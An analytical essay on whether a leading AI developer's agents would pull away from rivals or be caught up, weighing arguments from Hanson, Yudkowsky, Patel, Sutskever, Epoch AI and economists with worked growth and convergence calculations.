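One argument for this view is that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests a general ability that a designer could increase. Yudkowsky guessed that a trading firm would slip in the rankings if its staff had 30 fewer IQ points, and he considered 30 points tiny compared with what new brain machinery could do. Hanson replied that the correlation might have more ordinary causes. People who are clever in different ways may tend to have children together, or some brains may have more resources for every task. Yudkowsky had also said in the debate that all healthy people share the same complex mental machinery. If they do, we can learn little from differences in IQ about what new machinery would add.

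Yudkowsky also pointed to failures of human reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see several cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "every even number has a vowel on its back". The right choice is the even numbers and the consonants, but people often get it wrong. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that it isn't clear these errors hurt people much in real decisions. Cheaper computing will make machines more reliable without any new insight. So there may be real room for improvement, but every developer could make the same improvements.

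Two of the reasons were that humans have completely outcompeted chimpanzees and that a chimpanzee raised among humans does not become a scientist. Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change in design must have made an enormous difference, since the two species separated only about five million years ago and have almost the same brain areas. Hanson credited culture, because once our ancestors had language, they could accumulate what each generation learned, and chimpanzees could not copy them. He also said that people of low intelligence can't do top-level science either, and that chimpanzees don't do even simple jobs because, like most animals, they won't take orders.

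That last reply is the weakest of Hanson's answers. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said that they could do many of the jobs in a laboratory, which didn't answer the question. His point about culture is much better because it explains how a small change in the brain could have had huge effects once, by letting knowledge accumulate, without implying that more such changes remain to be found. An AI that can read and write already has the access to accumulated knowledge that language gave our ancestors.

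Yudkowsky also gave the invention of science as a reason. The same experimental method worked in chemistry and biology, so he called science a "core trick" for producing knowledge in any field. Hanson replied that people had probably tried something similar many times before, and that it succeeded once enough of them could communicate. It required no change to anyone's brain. Science does seem to be a powerful general method, but its inventors did not keep it to themselves, and it worked better as more people joined.

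Finally, Yudkowsky observed that researchers trying to build general AI worked on architectures and shared little content, much as separate species don't share genes. Hanson said that these researchers were a small minority and that most of the field collected small improvements. He didn't think the minority's choice to work on architecture was evidence that it brings large gains. Yudkowsky's observation is also out of date. Sutskever told Patel that today's pretrained models are all very similar because companies train them on the same data.

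In most of his replies, Hanson offers another explanation for the same facts. This weakens Yudkowsky's case but doesn't show that large insights don't exist. Hanson had five separate reasons for thinking they don't. A later development also favours Hanson. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, predicting protein structures was a milestone on an AI's way to overwhelming power. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020 but did not go on to improve itself.

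Hanson conceded one route to a sudden lead, which is scanning a human brain and running it as software. The copy would be useless until it was fully correct, and then it would work as well as a person. If computers were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. He thought this combination relatively unlikely.

A reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that the leader might not need large insights. The first AI researcher to surpass every human might produce ordinary insights 10 or 100 times as fast as the best human. That would be a big advantage over any one person, but the leader has to outpace all its rivals combined, and they might soon have such researchers too.

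### Copies that pool what they learn

In November 2025, Patel argued that one company could put copies of its model into every occupation and pool what they learn. Each copy would only have to learn on the job about as well as a person does. The argument doesn't require a brilliant insight or an AI that redesigns itself. No human organisation can pool learning this way, because people can't merge their minds, and Patel thinks the merged model would in effect be superintelligent.

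When Patel asked about the gains from running many copies of a top researcher, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because people who think differently are more useful than duplicates. This objection is stronger against self-improvement, where a million identical researchers might all try the same ideas, than against pooling, where copies start out identical but have different experiences. For example, a copy that spends a year in a hospital will have different things to teach than one that spends the year in a shipyard.

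In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described how the researcher Beren Millidge imagines the merging. Agents do jobs, then report back to a "hive mind" model, whose developer trains it in large batches on what they have learned. The agents could be specialists, each with a shared core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge its job requires. This might suit what is known about forgetting, because large batches help protect old knowledge, and each specialist could still keep details that matter only to its employer. But nobody has shown it working across a whole economy.

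Pooling by itself makes an agent a faster learner. It can also raise the growth exponent if better agents get more work. Suppose that N copies work in a domain and

dx/dt = N^a·x^q

where q measures how much existing skill helps further learning and a measures how well the copies' experience adds up. At a = 1, twice as many copies learn twice as fast. At a = 0.5, it takes four times as many. If the number of copies that clients hire is proportional to skill, then p = q + a. With q = 0.5, p is 1.5 when experience adds up perfectly, so the leader pulls away. But if a is only 0.25, because most copies see the same things, p is 0.75 and rivals with the same curve catch up in percentage terms. Patel expects the benefit of extra copies to diminish. And once copies hold every job in a domain, N stops growing and this boost to p ends.

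A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that the individual copies need not be good learners, and treats all of an AI company's agents as one organisation. The organisation would notice from customers' complaints that its agents lack some skill, do the work of thousands of engineers to build training exercises, train on them and update the model. The commenter supposes that it needs 1,000 times as much data as a person would, but has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. With 20,000 copies, it would have enough data in a twentieth of the time a person needs.

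The comment makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. A similar exception should apply wherever attempts are few or results come slowly. If it takes five years to find out whether an investment was wise, 20,000 copies can make 20,000 investments, but they still have to wait five years to learn from the outcomes. A collective would therefore probably master customer service long before diplomacy.

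The two arguments for dominance could also work together, if AI systems that can't yet learn on the job helped invent ones that can. Patel finds this implausible. He doubts that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. The commenter replied that such systems would only have to speed up ordinary research. If they wrote nearly all the code and analysed experiments well, 5 to 15 years of remaining work might take 1 to 3. They disagree here mostly about how much of AI research today's kind of system can do.

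### Train once, run many copies

The research organisation Epoch AI gives a different reason for increasing returns, which would hold even if models learned nothing after release. A developer pays to train a model once, and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. A developer with more computing power can therefore use it both to train a better model and to run more copies of that model.

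Let T be the computing power that goes into training and I the amount that goes into running the model, which engineers call inference. Epoch makes two assumptions. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is proportional to I. And a developer can swap one kind of computing for the other: a model with ten times the training needs only 1/10^γ as much computing power to do the same work. Together these give

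output ∝ I·T^γ

Epoch's earlier research suggests that γ is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Its worked example begins with 10^26 arithmetic operations for training and the same number for inference:

| Training (10^26 operations) | Inference (10^26 operations) | Relative output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling everything quadruples output. If γ were 0.5, it would multiply output by 2.8, which is still more than double.

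Epoch's formula describes economic growth, but it also bears on concentration. At γ = 1, a developer with ten times as much computing power as its rival produces 100 times as much. Two developers that split the world's computers evenly and each train their own model together produce only half of what a single developer could with all of them. Developers would therefore have a constant incentive to merge, or to rent their computers to whoever has the best model. But the extra output would tend to push prices down, so income would tend to rise less than output, and Epoch's calculation leaves out price effects.

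To show how this could feed on itself, Epoch imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the new chips go back into AI. K is the stock of chips, half used for training and half for inference:

dK/dt = ½·K·T

dT/dt = ½·K

If K and T both start at 1, K reaches 1.9 at t = 1, 6.3 at t = 2 and 399 at t = 3, and goes to infinity at t = 3.14. As K becomes large, its growth approaches the pattern for p = 1.5. A second economy that follows the same path half a unit of time later would have about 70% as many chips as the first at t = 1 and 5% as many at t = 3. Epoch calls many of the assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out.

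The trade between training and inference also has limits. Any one technique works over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch shows that increasing returns can continue despite this if training and inference grow together, but not forever, because producing even one word takes some minimum amount of computation, and for any task there is probably a point where more training stops helping. After that, doubling the computing power only doubles the output.

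### What has to be true for one agent to dominate

For the best learner to dominate, skill has to transfer widely. In Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments, an AI that becomes good at designing minds has to become good at law, engineering and everything else as a result. Pooling what copies learn requires less transfer. A merged model could be very useful with a thousand unrelated skills, as long as learning one didn't damage the others. But if learning contract review didn't improve its tax advice, a rival could still compete with it in tax advice on equal terms. A lead in one domain can become a lead in the next only if what the copies learn in the first speeds up learning in the second.

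Patel recalls a biologist telling him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that jobs are full of small local tasks like this one. If most of what a copy learns at work applies only to its own laboratory, merging it with what other copies have learned gains very little.

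To dominate, the leader also has to get far enough ahead before it reaches a ceiling on performance. Yudkowsky's argument about the flaws in human reasoning suggests that the ceiling for thinking in general is high, but it may be low in some domains where agents earn money. If a moderately trained model can already do a company's bookkeeping perfectly, a better learner can offer that company only a lower price.

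The view also assumes that little of what the leader learns can reach its rivals. Yudkowsky argued that, even if knowledge has increasing returns, the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Our ancestors, by contrast, did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. He thought an AI would be more likely to pull away like this if there were few leading projects, if they kept their research secret, and if their systems differed so much that one could hardly use another's improvements.

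Yudkowsky also thought that fast enough growth would make secrecy almost unnecessary. If a discovery led to overwhelming power within five seconds, no rival could be expected to make the same discovery in that time. Even a seven-day lead could be decisive if the last stage of growth were steep enough. Patel agrees that a sudden, complete solution to continual learning would decide the winner, but he expects progress to be gradual, with rivals copying each step. In 2013 Yudkowsky still leaned towards a single winner, mainly because he expected such large returns. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared advances, and this helped persuade him that the alternative was "not completely unthinkable".

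## The view that returns fall and rivals catch up

If each improvement is harder for the leader than the last, rivals can nearly catch up without a brilliant insight of their own. There are three separate arguments for this view, based on the computing power developers use for training, the experience agents gain at work, and the value of skill once it is plentiful.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

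*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that train language models on the same kind of text. Both begin by spending $1,000 on a model. One keeps the same budget every year, while the other, which represents the leading companies, multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year.

They measure the models by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. Their formula is

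L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Even unlimited computing power would leave a loss of 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is avoidable, but the exponent is so small that halving the avoidable part takes about 87 times as much computing power.

Both developers also benefit from general progress. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The fixed budget therefore buys 3.9 times as much effective computing power every year, and the growing budget 14 times as much. If $1,000 buys 10^20 operations at the start, the formula gives these results:

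| Year | Growing budget | Loss on fixed budget | Loss on growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.712 | 1.700 | 0.012 |

By year 10 the leader is spending 336,000 times as much as its rival, and the gap is less than half of what it was in year 3. The gap peaks at

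t = ln[ln(g_h·g_alg·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_alg)] / (α·ln g_i)

where g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, and α is 0.155. This gives 3.3 years. An older estimate of α, 0.057, delays the peak to about ten years. The clock starts when the fixed budget was last enough for a leading model, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 2017 for $1,000.

The last row of the table is impossible, since $113 trillion is roughly what the whole world produces in a year, but the argument doesn't depend on that row. Gundlach and colleagues also tried stopping the growth in investment after five years, and this made little difference to the gap.

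### What the convergence depends on

The difference in avoidable loss between the two models shrinks, but the ratio does not. In year 10 the fixed-budget model has about seven times the leader's avoidable loss, and this ratio grows by 22% a year as long as the leader's budget keeps growing. Similarly, two agents near the ceiling in the growth models became almost equally accurate, while one still made twice as many mistakes as the other.

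Gundlach and colleagues defend the difference in loss as the better measure by asking how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The judge would need about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens when the gap is largest, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. The models become harder to tell apart, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. A human reader would need much more text than the judge, though a client who hires an agent for a year will also see much more of its work.

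They also convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The leader's advantage on the test appears, grows and then disappears. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. For a more extreme case than theirs, suppose one agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98%. If the job has 100 steps and all must be right, the first agent succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%.

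The calculation also assumes that every developer gets the better algorithms. If the fixed-budget developer got cheaper hardware but none of the new algorithms, the gap would peak at 0.55 in year 6 and would still be 0.49 in year 10, more than five times the figure in the table. Diminishing returns alone would close the gap, but over decades. So most of the fast convergence comes from the assumption that new algorithms spread to every developer, which needs separate evidence.

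Most people with small budgets pay to use a model, or download one and run it, rather than train their own. Using a conservative estimate of how fast prices fall, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price grows ninefold each year. A model ten times as large corresponds to one trained with 100 times as much computing power, so users catch up much faster than trainers do and can eventually afford to run the best model available.

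The 2025 data fit this part of the argument best. On a public leaderboard, the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been quickly catching up with the best models at any price. The evidence on training was inconclusive. With the size of open models as a rough stand-in for training budgets, the gap looked constant or even seemed to be widening.

Making AI models cheap to use does not necessarily help the leader's rivals. A law firm that rents the leader's model catches up in skill with every other firm that rents it, but the leader collects the rental fees from all of them. The rivals gain only if one of them can supply the cheap model.

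### The exceptions

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the convergence to both models approaching the same fixed target, human text. They acknowledge that this may not hold when AI systems learn by reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves. Two developers may then be teaching their models different things, with no shared floor of 1.7 for both to approach. This exception is large because much of current agents' skill comes from reinforcement learning, and the loss formula describes only pretraining.

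Another problem is that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. Only a small fraction of text contains elementary arithmetic, so a model that can't add has only a slightly higher average loss than one that can. But to predict that small fraction, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic.

They also make an exception for contests. An agent can look for situations its opponent doesn't know how to handle, and a small edge may be enough to win most of the time, as it is in a running race. Developers whose computing power grows exponentially might keep pulling away from the others, at least until both sides approach perfect play. Litigation and financial trading are closer to such contests than to predicting text.

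Even if the gap closes, the leader stays far ahead for several years. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window" because regulators would have only a few large companies to watch, but they add that small groups could accumulate power and influence during it. Their model includes no mechanism that would remove this power when the gap closes.

### What the millionth consultant learns

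Although Patel expects pooling to be powerful, he doubts that the first company to achieve it would dominate the market. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he imagines a developer that sends out AI consultants. Each of the first 1,000 learns a great deal from its work, and each of the next 1,000 learns less. He doubts that the millionth will see anything very important that the other 999,999 missed. He guesses that learning from deployment will follow a power law in the number of copies, but he doesn't estimate the exponent.

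A simple calculation shows what his guess depends on. Suppose that the cases in a domain differ in how common they are, and that the k-th most common one turns up with a frequency proportional to k^(−a). (This a describes the cases, and is not the exponent that described pooling.) After n cases, the agents have probably seen every type that occurs more often than about once in n. These are roughly the n^(1/a) most common types. Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer types gives the chance that the next case is new:

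chance of a new case ≈ constant × n^(1/a − 1)

After a million cases, the factor n^(1/a − 1) is 0.001 if a = 2 and 0.06 if a = 1.25. The constant is close to 1 in both examples, at about 0.7 and 1.1. If each consultant handles 100 cases and all of them pool what they learn, each meets about this many cases that no earlier copy has seen:

| Consultant | New cases if a = 2 | New cases if a = 1.25 |
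|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.2 | 27 |
| 1,000th | 0.22 | 11 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.007 | 2.7 |

If a = 2, Patel is clearly right, since fewer than one in a hundred of the last consultants would see anything new. If a = 1.25, the millionth consultant still sees two or three cases that nobody has seen before. Returns fall in both columns, but a million copies are still worth having in the second.

If skill is the number of types of case that an agent's copies have learned to handle, and clients hire copies in proportion to skill, the calculation also gives a growth exponent of p = 2 − a. This is the formula Aaron Roth derived for AI research, with α equal to 1/a. When a = 2, the exponent is 0 and skill grows linearly. When a = 1.25, the exponent is 0.75. It stays below 1 for any a above 1, so a head start shrinks in percentage terms however long the tail of rare cases is. A percentage lead would widen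 only if experience also made the agent better at learning from the next case, which this calculation leaves out.

A rival with less experience could still be at a disadvantage for a long time. Suppose the leader's copies have handled a million cases and the rival's 100,000. With a = 2, the next case is unfamiliar to the leader 0.07% of the time and to the rival 0.22% of the time, and few clients would notice the difference. With a = 1.25, the figures are 6.8% and 10.8%. The ratio between them is smaller, 1.6 instead of 3.2, but clients would care much more about a gap of four percentage points than one of 0.15.

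Patel adds that earlier feedback loops did not protect anyone's lead. The three biggest companies kept taking turns in first place, with others not far behind, although people had expected a company with more chat users, or with synthetic data from its own models, to improve faster and so attract more users. He suspects that rivals caught up by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours or reverse-engineering products. That would explain the lead changes as well as falling returns would, so the lead changes are only weak evidence about how much the millionth copy learns.

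### How long the tail is

The value of accumulated experience surely differs between jobs. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that over 99% of the subtasks in doing someone's taxes come up fairly often and aren't hard, and that an AI could ask the taxpayer about the rest, as human accountants already do. He also recalls that accountants at a prestigious firm once left out his city tax altogether, so an AI wouldn't have to be perfect to do better than human accountants.

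His 99% is a guess, and it may be less reassuring than it sounds. If a tax return has 100 subtasks and 1% of subtasks are unusual, about 63% of returns contain at least one. But an agent that reliably recognises unusual cases and asks about them doesn't need to have seen every one before, so the leader's extra experience is worth less.

Research probably has a much longer tail than tax, because researchers work on questions nobody has answered. The same may be true of consulting for companies in trouble, because each company's trouble developed differently.

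Rare cases may also bring higher fees than common ones. With the short tail (a = 2), suppose the fee for the k-th most common case is proportional to k^0.75, so that the fee for the 10,000th is 1,000 times the fee for the first. After a million cases, the agent meets an unfamiliar case 0.07% of the time, but those cases make up about 16% of all the fees in the domain. The leader therefore still has a good reason to keep learning, which is easy to miss if one only counts cases.

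### The big world hypothesis

The argument so far has assumed a fixed list of cases for the agents to work through. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed think an agent will never finish such a list, a view they call the big world hypothesis. Javed presented it at the University of Alberta in March 2023. According to the summary in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore can't represent the best possible way to act.

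In their conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Part of what matters to him in that conversation is what the investors are thinking, which no stored data could tell him. An agent has to rely on severe approximations, and it does best when they suit the part of the world it is in. When it moves to another part, or the world changes, it has to learn again.

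*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the idea mathematically. It treats the world as a computer that can run any program, and the agent as one of the programs running inside it. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. An agent in this world would be a finite pattern of cells on an infinite grid. However large the pattern is, it can't contain the whole grid, so the agent is always limited by its capacity.

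They then give the agent a goal called interactivity, which is to behave in increasingly complex ways that it can still predict from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction errors are when it keeps learning than when it stops. By this measure, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the type behind current language models, struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are simpler, did better and improved as they got larger.

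Much of this conclusion follows from the choice of goal, which rewards an agent for continuing to learn. An agent that reviews contracts is paid to find faulty clauses, and if contracts hardly change, it can stop learning and keep its clients. Lewandowski and colleagues show that the idea of a world where learning never ends is coherent, but they don't show that any particular profession is like that.

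The big world hypothesis could also favor the leader. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that a good test environment for continual learning should have no diminishing returns to an agent's capacity, and that the best agent of limited size should never stop learning in it. These are requirements for a simulator, not findings about the real world. But if a real domain met them, an agent with more computing power would keep benefiting from it, and there would be no shared limit on performance at which rivals could catch up.

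Change wipes out the advantage of a head start, but it still favours whichever agent is learning from the most clients now. Suppose that anything an agent learned more than a year ago is useless, that a = 1.25, and that the leader's copies handle a million cases a year. A rival that enters ten years late with equally many copies draws level after one year, because the leader's earlier experience no longer counts. A rival that handles only 100,000 cases a year will keep meeting unfamiliar cases 10.8% of the time, against the leader's 6.8%, for as long as the leader keeps its larger share of the work.

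### When more intelligence stops paying

Skill might also keep rising while its payoff levels off. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The intelligence part is any work that people or machines can do remotely. The physical part includes machines and buildings but also surgery, live courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching, because somebody has to be there. Output depends on both:

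Y = [τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input, and τ is the weight on the physical input. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither input is productive without the other.

With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 2PI/(P + I). If P and I both start at 1, output is 1. With P held at 1, raising I to 10 lifts output to 1.82 and raising it to 100 lifts output to 1.98, but no amount of intelligence lifts it above 2. This limit comes from the fixed P rather than from a ceiling on skill, since the AI in the example is still getting better.

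The height of the ceiling depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. Kording and Marinescu have no direct estimate of ρ, so they borrow one from how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, which gives about −0.67. They choose τ = 0.2 for illustration. With these values, and P and I again starting at 1, returns to intelligence would fall, but output could still rise about 11-fold before it levelled off. If ρ is positive, there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0.5 and equal weights, for example, raising I to 100 lifts output to about 30.

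Their evidence that returns to intelligence do fall is suggestive. Two future Nobel laureates had IQ scores too low to join a long study of gifted children in the United States, and average cognitive ability dips slightly among the very highest earners. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, savings were 1.4% of working time across the whole workforce.

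These small effects could have other causes. Differences between people are weak evidence about an AI system far outside the human range. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* offers a simpler explanation for the chatbots' small effects, that the models lacked abilities most jobs need. Patel argues that companies would adopt the models very quickly if they worked like human employees. A tool would have little effect on productivity if it weren't good enough, or if it were better than anyone could use. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so newer data should help distinguish these two explanations.

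Saturation would reduce what a better learner gains from its skill. Kording and Marinescu's formula describes a whole economy, but if it also held for two companies with one unit of physical capacity each, a company with 20 units of intelligence would produce only 5% more than one with 10. If the first company instead had 10 units of intelligence and two units of physical capacity, it would produce 83% more than the second. The scarce input also earns most of the income. With one unit of physical capacity and 10 of intelligence, and each input paid according to what a little more of it would add, intelligence earns only 9% of the total. Advantage would then go to whoever owns the laboratories, factories and robots, and an AI developer that became rich early could buy them.

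This matters less for work that needs hardly any physical input, such as contract review or software. Two contract reviewers don't compete for factory space, and if they charge the same price, a client may hire the better one.

### When AI also builds physical capacity

The ceiling holds only while physical capacity stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu treat it as nearly fixed because it grows much more slowly than AI. They report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while America's capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 thirty years later, and the decline has been slowing.

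If AI systems design, build and run machines, some of what they produce becomes new physical capacity, which raises the ceiling on output. In the example with equal weights, output approaches but can't exceed 2P, however abundant intelligence becomes. If a tenth of output goes into new capacity and nothing wears out, capacity and output both grow by 20% a year, doubling about every four years.

This is exponential growth, or p = 1. Two companies that reinvest the same share would keep the same ratio of capacity, so the one with less would not catch up. The leader would pull away in percentage terms only if it reinvested more or its AI kept finding cheaper ways to build machines than its rival's did. AI could also weaken the limit by turning physical work into remote work, for example if clients came to accept an online hearing in place of a lawyer in court. This would raise ρ in the formula,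 and the ceiling would disappear if ρ rose above zero.

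## The view that many specialists each keep their own field

A rival that could catch up may decide not to try, as Sutskever expects. Learning would then compound within each field, giving one agent or a few most of the advantage there. Different agents would lead in different fields.

In their interview, Patel asked why the gains wouldn't all go to the first company with a model that keeps learning on the job. Sutskever first noted that AI companies have so far competed on price, then added that rivals would compete by specialising. "Competition loves specialization," he said, in evolution as well as in markets. One company's AI would be much better at some complicated area of the economy, another company's at a different area, and a third's at litigation.

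Patel asked whether this contradicts the idea of a human-like learner, which can learn any job. Sutskever agreed that such a learner can, but said that once a company has used a huge amount of computing power and experience to become phenomenal at one thing, others will look at what it has learned and not want to start learning the same thing.

Patel replied that this would require many companies to build the human-like learner at the same time, so that each could specialize in a different field. If one company built it first, it could have copies learning every job in the economy, which seems feasible. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things would go differently. The only reason he gave was that practice differs from theory.

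He had partly answered this earlier in the interview, when he said that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time, which is close to the condition Patel named. But "roughly" could mean a year apart, and a year may be long enough for fast learners to fill a lot of jobs. He still needs to explain why a company with money and a general learner would leave a profitable field to somebody else.

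### When entering a field doesn't pay

Suppose B's developer would have to spend $100 million to match A at litigation. B would then share the market with A and earn $8 million a year after running costs. If the market lasts ten years, B would earn $80 million in total, which is $20 million less than the investment, so its developer stays out. If B had the market to itself, it would earn $30 million a year, or $300 million in total, and the same investment would make a profit of $200 million.

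Two equally good agents earn less together than one earns alone because they compete on price. A's developer has already spent its $100 million and can't get it back, so it will keep selling at any price above its running costs. If competition pushed the price down to running costs, B would earn nothing, and even an entry cost of $1 million would keep it out. One agent can therefore keep a field to itself even when several others are able to learn it.

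This puts Sutskever's two answers in tension. Rivals push prices down only if they enter the field, and if the investment needed to learn it keeps them out, the incumbent can keep charging high prices. His first answer fits fields where matching the leader takes little investment, and his second fits fields where it takes a lot.

Several things could change the decision of B's developer:

| Situation | Cost of entry ($m) | Return over ten years ($m) | Gain or loss ($m) |
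|---|---|---|---|
| B shares the market | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| B can copy 60% of the skill at a tenth of the cost | 46 | 80 | +34 |
| B already has 30% of the skill from related work | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| B displaces A completely | 100 | 300 | +200 |

Even a small chance of displacing A can justify B's entry. If B has a probability q of taking the whole market and otherwise shares it, its expected return in millions of dollars is 80 + 220q, which is above 100 once q exceeds 9%. A new method that made A's experience worthless might give B that chance. However, these figures don't discount future income. If B's investors want 10% a year, a share of the market is worth only $49 million today and the whole market $184 million. B would then need about a 38% chance of displacing A, and already having 30% of the skill would no longer make entry worthwhile.

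The example explains why B stays out of a field that A already holds, but not why A would stop at one field. An empty field costs $100 million to learn and returns $300 million, so the first company with a general learner should want all of them.

A shortage of money would slow the first company down. Suppose there are 100 such fields, and the company starts with $500 million, enough for five. If it can learn a field instantly and reinvests everything it earns, it holds between eight and nine fields after two years, so a rival arriving then would find more than 90 empty. But investors could triple their money by lending the company the $10 billion it needs for all 100. The specialists can therefore survive only if something other than a shortage of money holds the first company back.

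### How practice locks in a pattern

Economists have studied a similar question about countries. Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease*, modelled trade between countries whose industries become more productive with experience. Once chance has given a country an industry, its growing experience tends to keep the industry there. Robert Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, took his learning formula from Krugman. In his model each country can make two goods. If h is a country's skill at making a good and u is the share of its workforce that makes it, then for each good

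output ∝ h·u

dh/dt = δ·h·u

where δ is how fast people learn that good by making it. This is p = 1 within each good, with no transfer to the other. Under free trade, each country makes whichever good earns it more, gets better at making it, and so has even more reason to keep making it.

Suppose A starts with 1.1 units of skill at contracts and 1 at tax advice, B starts with the reverse, and δ is 0.2 for both. Each works only in its better field. After ten years, A has 8.1 units at contracts and still 1 at tax advice, and B has the reverse. The 10% difference in each field has become eightfold, although both agents learn at the same rate. Lucas wrote that learning of this kind will "tend to lock in place an initial pattern of production".

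A country may leave a good to other countries even if it is better than they are at making that good. If A has 4 units of skill at contracts and 2 at tax, and B has 1 at each, A still does best by leaving tax to B, provided that tax work pays between one and two times as much per unit as contract work. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on A having too few workers to do everything. The same applies to an AI developer while computing power is scarce, because each copy of its agent that gives tax advice is one fewer copy reviewing contracts. If computing power became plentiful, A would no longer have this reason to leave tax to B.

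The agent that holds the fastest-learning field doesn't necessarily become the richest. Suppose skill grows by 10% a year in one field and 4% in another. The first field's product becomes relatively cheaper, by an amount that depends on how readily buyers switch to it, measured by the elasticity of substitution. In Lucas's model, if the elasticity is 2, the slower specialist's income grows by 7% a year, measured in units of the first product, against 10% for the faster one. If the elasticity is 0.8, the slower specialist's income grows by 11.5%, overtaking the faster one's growth rate. Income can therefore be spread more evenly across fields than skill is, or the order can reverse.

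Lucas knew that his formula exaggerates the lock-in. In any one activity, he noted, people learn quickly at first, then slowly, then not at all. He kept δ constant to represent a world where new goods keep arriving and producers carry over some of their skill from the old ones. He also named two forces that the model leaves out. As people get richer, their demand shifts, for example away from food, and new goods arrive while learning on old ones slows down. He guessed that the second force matters more.

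Brezis and Krugman noticed a similar pattern in cities, where learning among neighbouring firms sustains an established industrial centre, but new development at some point tends to go elsewhere. Johnson (2018), in *Economic Growth and the Evolution of Comparative Advantage*, cites evidence that the industries in which countries have an advantage change significantly over time. He attributes this to learning that spreads between industries that employ people in the same occupations. If AI agents are similar, the greatest threat to an incumbent in contract review should come from agents in fields that involve the same kinds of task, because they already have part of the skill they need.

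### Knowledge and design

Lucas assumes that skill is specific to a particular good. In his debates with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson gave a reason to think something similar is true of minds. He expects future superintelligences to get their broad abilities mainly from a vast stock of knowledge and computing power, and only in small part from better general design. In a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, he gave five reasons to think powerful insights into design are rare.

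One argument for this view is based on research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so if this pattern holds, an insight that improved all of it would be exceptionally rare.

Hanson's best illustration is in the 2008 part of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, later published as a book. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools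 also need thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky blamed weak feedback, meaning that the team's output didn't improve its own abilities quickly enough, and this single case is consistent with either explanation.

Hanson's second reason on Overcoming Bias is historical. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but it made that ability grow faster. Farming and industry followed the same pattern. Hanson infers that all three changes worked by spreading innovations further and faster. Three events are a small sample, and they most directly support the idea that innovations spill over to others, which would weaken specialists as well as a single leader.

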